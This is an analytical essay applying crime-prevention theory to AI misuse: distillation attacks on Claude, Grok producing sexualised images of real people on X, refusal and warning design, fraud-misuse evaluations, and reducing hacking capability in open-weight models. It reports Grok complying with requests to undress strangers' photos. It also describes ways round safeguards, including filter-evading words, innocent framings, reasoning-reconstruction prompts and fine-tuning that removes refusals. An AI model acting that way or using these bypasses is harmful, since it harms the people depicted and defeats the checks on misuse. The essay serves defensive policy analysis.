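The cheapest measure that Collier and colleagues examined was a set of search adverts. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to warn young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During those months, attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American addresses grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

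Collier and colleagues doubted that fear explained this. They thought booter users told each other that the attacks did little harm and were more or less legal, and that the adverts made this harder for newcomers to believe. If so, the adverts worked by removing an excuse, and they worked on the mundane offenders and beginners for whom Cornish and Clarke had recommended such techniques. The warning also appeared at the right time, when the person was looking for a seller.

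The evidence comes from one campaign in one country. When other European police forces copied it, the short-term results were mixed. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* reported that the FBI and the National Crime Agency had used the research in planning their strategies, but also raised the question of who should hold the police accountable if they used targeted messages more widely.

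Similar adverts might work on people who buy stolen AI access. If a teenager believes that the keys behind a cheap chatbot were donated, one sentence saying they were stolen could remove that excuse. The adverts would not work this way on the people who steal the keys, because they already know where the keys came from.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The method can work with little material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. With translations, these became 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company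 Alibaba.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers this way, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The questions focused on Claude's strengths, such as programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

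Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, who run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with other customers' ordinary requests. Storm-2139 ran a similar business on a smaller scale, using stolen keys instead of fraudulent accounts.

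NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint US advisory issued on 8 September, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies, bringing it to six. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share.

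The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence that the companies wanted the answers but doesn't show how much the answers helped. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 is also doubtful, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence for saying that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

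China has publicly rejected the accusations. In April, the Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Associated Press (2026) described another rebuttal the day after the September advisory. Privately, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They were open to acting against anything that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

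Distillation itself isn't illegal, and the Chinese officials and American agencies agree on that. The dispute is about false accounts, broken terms of service, the scale of the copying and how much it matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

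### Making the answers less useful to a copier

A provider can reduce what a copier gains without proving the copier's identity. The four main ways to do this each have some disadvantages for honest customers.

**Hiding the reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. A student model that sees the steps for a maths problem can learn the method as well as the result. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, therefore treats this reasoning as a prime target. The provider can withhold it or show a summary, which is an example of the situational crime prevention technique "conceal targets".

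Copiers have tried to get around hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic now uses classifiers to look for such requests. Hiding the reasoning does little to prevent copying on tasks where the copier needs only the answer, such as translation. It also takes away one way for honest customers to check the model's work. If a programmer's agent makes a strange decision, a summary of its reasoning may leave out the step where it went wrong.

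**Limiting volume.** The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier collects. The three American agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large business would.

A limit on each account is easy to evade with enough accounts. Anthropic's totals imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. If Anthropic capped every account at 1,000 exchanges, MiniMax would need 13,000 accounts for its 13 million exchanges, and a single reseller already had more than that. The cap would work only if new accounts were hard to get, for instance because each required a verified identity. No cap that customers would tolerate would stop a project that needs only 5,000 answers.

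A new company whose product suddenly becomes popular looks a lot like someone copying a model, because it goes from no use to heavy use in days and sends thousands of similar requests. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Volume limits put most of the burden on the biggest and fastest-growing customers, whom a provider least wants to annoy.

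**Altering the answers.** The agencies also recommend subtly changing the responses to suspected copiers so that copying is less useful. According to SecureWorld, their suggestions include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The provider wouldn't tell the suspect, because he would then switch to another account. This "denies benefits" in nearly the same way as an ink tag on a stolen coat. Its advantage over a ban is that a copier may spend months training on poor answers, whereas a ban would tell him within minutes that he needs a new account. However, the agencies report that the Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

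Silently weakening the model is the measure that is hardest on honest customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. Unlike customers whose accounts are blocked, they may not know they have anything to complain about. They pay full price for worse work, and may blame themselves or pass the mistakes on to their own customers. The agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told of any change, which assumes that the provider can tell a researcher's 50,000 test questions from a copier's. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may wonder whether this is happening to them, now that the practice is public.

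A newer method might work without identifying suspects. OpenTrain summarises experiments in which researchers rewrote a model's reasoning so that it stayed coherent and led to the same correct answer but was less useful for training. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting had a strong effect on models trained on the output, without worsening the original model's performance. If that holds outside the laboratory, a provider could rewrite the reasoning for all customers without making their answers worse, though they would be reading an edited account of how the model reached those answers.

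**Marking the outputs.** A watermark is more useful against a copier than against a fraudster, because a student model trained on watermarked answers may learn the pattern and reproduce it. The provider can then query the student model and check for the watermark, without help from an email company or a social network. This is close to branding cattle, so it fits the technique "identify property" well. In the same experiments, the researchers could detect the watermark from the rewritten reasoning in student models with essentially no false alarms. Earlier watermarks produced enough false alarms that a copier could plausibly deny copying.

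A good watermark does almost no harm to honest customers, but it might hurt other developers. Customers publish a great deal of model-written text, so a company that trained on ordinary web pages could pick up traces of a watermark without having queried the provider's model. A fair test would have to distinguish these faint traces from the strong one that deliberate copying leaves.

A watermark also doesn't stop anyone from using the copy, and it reduces the reward only if somebody acts on the proof. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying that amounted to theft. Just Security argues for this kind of government action, saying that the companies' technical defences haven't changed the incentives and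 won't deter Chinese developers. In the expected-gain formula, sanctions raise the penalty and a watermark raises the chance of being caught, so each deters more when the other is in place.

### Who controls the reward

Someone copying a model might spend $2 million on answers that would save him $10 million in research. If the provider makes those answers a tenth as useful for training, he saves only $1 million and loses $1 million overall. The provider can do this without courts, banks or police because every answer passes through its computers.

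Suppose a fraudster pays $20 for a batch of fake bank messages and takes $10,000 from the people who believe them. If the messages are a tenth as convincing and his takings fall in proportion, he still makes $980. He can also improve the messages by hand. The model's output is only a convenience to him, and the provider has no control over the money he takes.

Like the copier, the buyers in the Storm-2139 case wanted the output itself, so a filter that blocked an image left them with nothing for their subscription. The sellers wanted money. Microsoft couldn't interfere with that directly, but it could interfere with the supply of working keys that their income depended on.

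Copied answers also lose value over time. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that the old model's answers had already become less useful. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs. In April, Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, said that companies that build on copied abilities may not be able to maintain them as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Providers can still make new answers harder to get, even though they can't recover those they have already given.

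Spoiling a copier's answers has a limit as a control, because the copier wants the same answers that honest customers pay for. A shop can put an ink tag on every coat because the assistant removes it at the till, where a thief doesn't go. A copier pays like any other customer, so the provider has to identify him from his behaviour alone before it can spoil his answers. To deny a fraudster his reward, the provider would have to ask his bank to stop the payment.

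## Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Unlike the spies and copiers in the earlier cases, many of these users seem to have had no plan or budget. They saw other people doing it and could join in with one short message. Cornish and Clarke meant the "reduce provocations" and "remove excuses" techniques mainly for people like these, who are not fully committed to offending.

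### One reply under a stranger's photo

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a timeline. Grok's account on X, @Grok, could edit pictures from about April 2025, and in July xAI gave it a model that kept faces recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button led to Grok's separate website, but most of the images that caused concern came from @Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction, and @Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

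Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading a sexualised image of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one reply. This left almost no point in the crime script at which a half-hearted person might lose interest.

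*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Under one teenager's picture of herself, other users asked Grok to put her in an SS uniform or a bikini, or to sexualise her more explicitly, and Grok complied each time.

Bouchaud also had an AI model label 20,000 of Grok's images from the same week, and 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a similar method on images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted would have been sexualised. The sample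 included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualised images of women.

The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the 65 percent figure, though it could move the estimate for children by about a fifth in either direction. Consent is a bigger uncertainty. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't look at the original photos or the requests, so some people may have asked for pictures of themselves. The Guardian described a much smaller sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Together, these counts make it very likely that at least hundreds of thousands of the images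 were non-consensual.

### The crowd and its excuses

A public thread on X could supply several of Wortley's precipitators: the example of other users, the anonymity of a crowd, and the excuse that everyone does it or that nobody gets hurt. The Guardian's summary describes users coaching one another on how to word requests and suggesting variations on Grok's pictures. The Decoder reports that the surge began after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini. TechSpot noted that xAI had also given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August, so users who wanted to believe this was allowed had some encouragement from the company.

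Cornish and Clarke thought that provocations usually need many repetitions to work, but people on a social network can see that many in an afternoon. @Grok had been able to edit photos for about eight months, apparently without abuse on this scale, which suggests that opportunity alone wasn't enough. But the new button appeared in the same week as the crowd, so nobody can say how much of the surge came from imitation and how much from convenience.

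The technique "discourage imitation" includes repairing vandalism quickly so that the damage doesn't encourage more. On X, the equivalent was removing the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

X could have applied the "neutralize peer pressure" technique by removing the audience. In Grok's separate app, other people can see a picture only if the user shares a link. If @Grok had delivered edits of other people's photos the same way, it would still have made abusive pictures, but nobody could have shown off in the victim's replies or built on the previous person's request.

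xAI had prepared for a different kind of offender. Its privacy assessment, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada quotes, expected a few "bad actors" and proposed to tie their activity to accounts that the company could ban. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a low risk and didn't consider that large numbers of ordinary users might ask for them. Nor did xAI assess @Grok separately, because the account offered only another way to reach existing features. The regulator disagreed, since @Grok published its pictures to everyone in the thread.

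### The restrictions in order

xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. In early January, X added that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This answered the excuse that the machine had made the picture. But X put the rule in a public statement, and a user typing a reply under a photo might never have seen it.

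The dates in the table are mostly from the companies' evidence to the Canadian regulator.

| Date | Measure | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | X and xAI begin searching for abusive images and removing them | Discourage imitation |
| Early January | X says that prompting illegal content counts as uploading it | Set rules |
| 8 January | xAI blocks @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | Target harden |
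| 8 January | Only paying X subscribers can make images through @Grok | Control access to facilities |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to its other versions of Grok, for paying and free users | Target harden |
| 16 and 22 January | X issues stricter internal guidelines on unwanted sexual content | Strengthen formal surveillance |
| By June | Free users lose image generation in the main image section of Grok's own app | Control access to facilities |

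The first entry for 8 January is doubtful. Futurism (2026) reported that on 9 January paying users could still have Grok undress people, and that the web version still did it for free. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, X went further than the paid-only limit under pressure from European regulators. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X then announced that no user, paying or not, could have @Grok put real people in revealing clothes, and that Grok would refuse to generate pictures of real people in bikinis where such pictures are illegal.

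By mid-January, close to 10 percent of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing. The paid-only limit, the early blocks and the bad publicity probably all contributed to this figure, but no data separate their effects.

### What the paid-only limit did

Subscribing takes a few minutes and a bank card, so the subscriber limit slightly raised the effort of misuse. A card also reduces anonymity by giving X a name it could pass to the police, but this deters users only if they think about it. X did report some accounts to the police, and it could have deterred more users by displaying a warning beside the image tool that it would do so.

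The limit mainly added a subscription price, which is a poor deterrent. If the subscription costs $8 a month, a person who makes one picture pays $8 for it, while a person who makes 34 pays about 24 cents each, so the limit deters curious people more than persistent ones. It may also give people an excuse, because they tend to assume that they may use what a company has sold them. In an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues, a researcher named Lefkowitz concluded that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

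Fontana and colleagues collected their own data after the restrictions, sampling public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model picked out suspicious cases and a person checked them. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations, or about 3 percent, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. This criterion is stricter than "minimal clothing", so the fall from 53 percent to 3 percent overstates the improvement. The users had presumably paid, since only subscribers could make images through @Grok by then.

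X told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had roughly halved violations. The regulator replied that it was unclear what total X had halved.

### Regulators and courts

Canada has gone furthest. On 11 June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent. It recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. X and xAI disagreed with the findings and kept the tool running, though they accepted yearly outside audits. The regulator left the complaint unresolved. Philippe Dufresne, the commissioner, has called for the power to fine companies and issue binding orders.

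Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January. By 14 October the British regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, which was still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of the three yearly risk reports X had produced under the Act mentioned Grok as a risk.

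In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards. Neither case has been decided. From 1 August, Minnesota banned apps and websites that make sexualised images, with fines of $500,000. xAI challenged the ban and failed (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). An EU ban on such tools took effect in early December.

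All of these actions treat the company as a place manager that failed to control its premises. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

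### Experiments with warnings

X and xAI changed too many things at once for anyone to tell what a warning alone would have done. The Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard has tested warnings directly, with a team that includes Wortley.

For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) set up a decoy website that claimed to offer such pornography. Each of the 419 people who tried to enter was randomly shown either no message or one of four warnings. The warnings said that the material could harm the viewer, that it could harm the people pictured, that police could trace visitors, or that the material might be illegal. Without a warning, 73 percent clicked through, compared with 38 to 52 percent of those who saw one, depending on the message. The warnings therefore deterred about three to five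 of every ten people who would otherwise have entered.

The messages about police tracing and illegality worked best. Fear of getting caught explains this result at least as well as conscience does. The trial also measured only one click on one site, and some of those who turned back may have looked elsewhere.

A second trial by Prichard's team, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), is closer to what happened on X. Young men came to a decoy site that offered free pornography in return for uploading sexual images of women. Those who saw a warning were less likely to go ahead.

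When people in Britain searched Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse, the site showed no results. Instead, it displayed a warning and the reThink chatbot, which offered to connect them with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied about 18 months of data from March 2022. The chatbot appeared some 2.8 million times. In 82 percent of the sessions that set off a warning, the user did not search for such material again. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for more information about the helpline and sent 490 visitors to the helpline's website.

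Only about one appearance in 1,700 led to a request for information, so the offer of help can't explain why most people stopped. The warning may have put them off, or they may have noticed that the search didn't work. Pornhub had no comparison group that saw the block without the warning, and the data don't show who went to another site.

### Wording a refusal

A model's refusal is much like a blocked search on Pornhub. The model can simply decline the request, or it can also explain why the request is a problem, what may happen next and where to find help.

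Research on refusals has mostly studied how people feel about them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which users found brief denials more frustrating than refusals that gave a reason or pointed them to something else. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an AI system that never, rarely or often refused, with or without an explanation. Explanations made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, though, which is different from a model declining to help.

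*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) comes closer to showing what happens after a refusal. It surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals, who rated the long-term effects of refusals on people seeking support as better than the short-term effects. These ratings are opinions, and only 13 of the users had received such a refusal themselves. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the wording of a refusal and recorded whether people gave up, reworded the request or went to another model. A provider could run such an experiment cheaply because it already sees the next request.

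Until someone does, Prichard's results are the best guide. They suggest that a refusal should name the rule and the consequence, for example that undressing a real person in a photo may be a crime and that the company reports such requests. The warning has to be true, or users will soon learn to ignore it. It shouldn't reveal which word set off the filter. Users of @Grok had already found that harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" got past its safeguards, and a detailed explanation would have helped them find such words faster.

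The same results support showing a usage policy where people make the decision. A sentence beside the "Edit Image" button would probably prevent more misuse than a clause the user accepted a year earlier. The Canadian regulator asked for progress on prominent warnings, but the ones xAI was exploring concerned the limitations and risks of AI output rather than the harm a user was about to do to someone.

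### People who ignore warnings

One objection is that warnings don't deter committed offenders. Fontana and colleagues mention a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that activity on three forums for making such images didn't fall after the United States introduced a new law against it. People who join these forums already know that others disapprove of what they do.

But much of the misuse comes from less committed people. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each. Fontana and colleagues' later cases involved 839 users. Of these, 669 appeared only once in the sample, while the nine most active accounted for about 310 of the 1,526 cases. A warning that stopped 40 percent of the 669 and nobody else would have prevented about 268 cases. Banning the nine after their second case would have prevented about 292. The 40 percent is invented, and some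 of the 669 had probably made other images, but the two measures clearly reach different people.

A provider can therefore warn a user at the first attempt and ban them after repeated ones. A warning takes little effort, and it prevents users from later claiming that nobody told them. It also helps the provider identify deliberate misuse, since a user who continues after reading it is less likely to have made a mistake. Warning first suits harms that build up over many small acts. If a single success could kill people, a provider can't safely use the first attempt to find out what kind of offender it is dealing with.

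### From a public app to an API

An API has no reply threads, so most of the crowd's influence disappears unless a customer uses the API to build an app with a public feed. The model's provider can't see that feed, and the app's developer decides what appears beside the button. But the provider can require developers to show its warnings to users and to send it a separate code for each user, so that it can distinguish one person's repeated attempts from the rest of the app's traffic.

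The requests look much the same through an API. In three-quarters of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues found, users combined two or more kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. Many of these changes look innocent on their own. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, including the original photo. A provider can do this only if the customer's software sends the earlier steps along with the latest one.

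Unlike X's subscribers, API customers usually pay for each request, so their bill grows with the number of images they make. But the customer is the developer, and if the app is free, the person requesting the image pays nothing.

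## Refusals, removed training data and models anyone can download

A warning does little to stop someone who has already decided to commit fraud, so providers also try to keep their models from helping. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how well this works by running 20,088 evaluations on 14 models.

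### Fraud requests to 14 models

Mai and colleagues chose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as the boss and tells an employee to transfer money. They divided each into a six-stage crime script: planning, researching the target, faking identities or documents, contacting and deceiving the victim, evading detection, and scaling up to more victims.

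For each stage, the researchers wrote an opening request and a follow-up, with separate versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. They worded each version in two ways, one openly criminal and the other giving an innocent reason, such as research for a talk on security. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured how usable an answer was. A refusal scored 1, generic information scored 2, material ready for use in a fraud scored 4, and a tool that could carry out the fraud almost by itself scored 6. The second measured how much an answer added to what a web search would find. Experts estimated what a search would find, and nobody ran the searches to check.

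On the first scale, 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" open-weight models, which third parties had trained further to stop them refusing, and 22.5 percent of their answers scored 4 or more. Without these two models, the overall 5.6 percent would probably have been between 4 and 5 percent.

An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, gave the most usable answers. Much more capable commercial models scored lower because they declined to answer. On the second scale, 10.7 percent of the uncensored models' answers scored 4 or more, only slightly more than the 7.5 percent for all models. Removing the refusals made the models more likely to help but did little to improve the help they could give.

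The type of criminal made little difference to the answers, but innocent wording raised the average usability score substantially, by 0.86 points. The effect of wording was largest for identity theft, where the requests were the most technical and models refused nearly all the openly criminal ones.

### How refusals and classifiers harden the target

If the model's help is the target, refusal training and classifiers are two ways to harden it. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it on sample requests, rewarding it for answering ordinary ones well and declining harmful ones. This second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Some effects of the training can remain after the refusals are gone. For example, one uncensored model wrote a backstory for a fake dating profile but also advised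 the user to be authentic and honest.

A classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and the provider blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate use. When people find a new way around the classifier, the provider can retrain it without changing the model.

Both methods work less well when an offender splits a crime into separate requests. In one of Mai and colleagues' tests, a model refused to list software for gathering intelligence without leaving traces, because the earlier questions suggested "malicious intent". In another run, the same model answered the same request with technical details. If a model refuses inconsistently, an offender can ask again, unless the provider is counting the attempts.

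The conclusion that models give little useful help needs updating for late 2026. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Almost no answers scored 5 or 6, because models at the time could rarely carry out such tasks by themselves. Models can now do so in hacking, at least. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describe tests in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their outer safeguards switched off, the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average.

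For fraud, nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models. The larger and newer models it tested weren't generally more helpful to criminals, so progress in AI alone may not have changed the result. The quality of the safeguards probably matters more, and it varies widely. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

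Fasano and colleagues published this on behalf of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But UK AISI and CAISI found much the same weakness in Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It is therefore still fair to say that a casual fraudster would get limited help from a well-protected closed model, but this is no longer true of hackers using the best open-weight models. The study also covered only text, while UK AISI is also concerned about realistic fake audio and video, including their use in live contact with a victim.

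### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, has tried to limit what its model can do instead of what it will agree to do. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training.

As that training progressed, the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation that some of the skill came from security material mixed into the general training data, and some from security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming.

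It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
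|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding a bug to fix, so a model that is good at programming will be fairly good at hacking even without training in it. K3.1 Pro also started from K3 and presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

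Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that advance the frontier of AI hacking. The company says that closed models released at least three months ago are still better at hacking. That comparison leaves out the closed models' safeguards. An attacker may find Kimi more useful than a stronger model like Claude, because he would have to get past Claude's refusals, classifiers and bans, while nobody monitors what he does with his own copy of Kimi.

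DeepSeek's model is a better comparison because it is also open. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored 90.5 on this test, above DeepSeek's 85.7, but with them it scored below DeepSeek. So by Moonshot's own measurements, the cuts avoided giving attackers a better open model than they already had. But attackers can use whichever open model is best, so the cuts lowered the best score available to them by 4.8 points, about half the drop in Kimi's own score.

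### Which safeguards survive a download

A download copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It doesn't copy the provider's sign-up page, servers or staff.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | The provider's service | Gone |
| Classifiers | Usually the provider's servers | Gone, unless the user runs one |
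| Refusal training | The weights | Present, but further training can remove it |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Missing until the user supplies it |

Leaving data out of a model's training set belongs under "control tools and weapons". It can still work when offenders run the model on their own computers, because it doesn't depend on deterring them.

Further training removes refusals fairly easily. The model already has the knowledge, so the user only has to train it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. If the knowledge is missing, the user has to supply it. For K3.1 Pro, that would require security texts, practice tasks with a way to check whether an exploit worked, and enough computing power to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to Forkast, K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. An intelligence agency could manage this training, but a lone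 fraudster almost certainly couldn't.

He may not have to train the model, though. K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once, so he can paste in published accounts of similar exploits along with the task. Moonshot's figures don't show how much of the lost ability this would restore. Leaving out training data should work best for knowledge that is hard to look up and has few honest uses. Hacking is a poor candidate, since defenders publish a great deal about it and programmers need much of the same knowledge.

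### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

Someone who downloads Kimi because Claude refused to help has switched tools, which is a form of displacement. Clarke (2012) explains in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* why the displacement objection worried him for decades. Blocking one opportunity sends people to another if opportunity only determines when and where they commit crimes, but it prevents some crimes if opportunity helps to cause them.

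Some of Clarke's strongest evidence is about suicide. In the late 1950s, domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide, accounted for about half of all suicides in England and Wales. To save money, the industry changed how it made the gas and later switched to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of suicides by gas fell by 2,345, while the number by all other methods rose by only 324. Between 1958 and 1975, the number by other methods rose by about 1,000, but two-thirds of that increase came before 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only 269.

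Motorcycle theft followed a similar pattern. After Germany began to enforce helmet laws in 1980, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, was conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 that year to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000, and bicycle thefts fell.

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 studies of situational prevention. Clarke reports that 68 of the studies found no displacement and the others found only partial displacement. Diffusion of benefits was found in 39. In Liverpool, for example, lockable gates across the alleys behind houses reduced burglary in nearby streets that had no gates. Two reviews from the 1990s also found that displacement was often absent and, where it occurred, smaller than the number of crimes prevented.

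These counts may be somewhat too favourable, because researchers can find displacement only where they look. If they check only neighbouring streets, they will miss a burglar who takes up fraud. The booter market's quick recovery after the police seizures also suggests that displacement can be faster online.

### When the substitute is a free download

Displacement tends to be limited when the alternative is worse for the offender. Clarke thought that few people turned to other methods of suicide because they were more difficult, painful or distasteful. He also describes how American phone companies ended the cloning of mobile phones, which had cost up to $800 million in one year. Fraudsters didn't move to the next most common phone fraud, opening accounts with false identification, which requires different skills and contact with the company.

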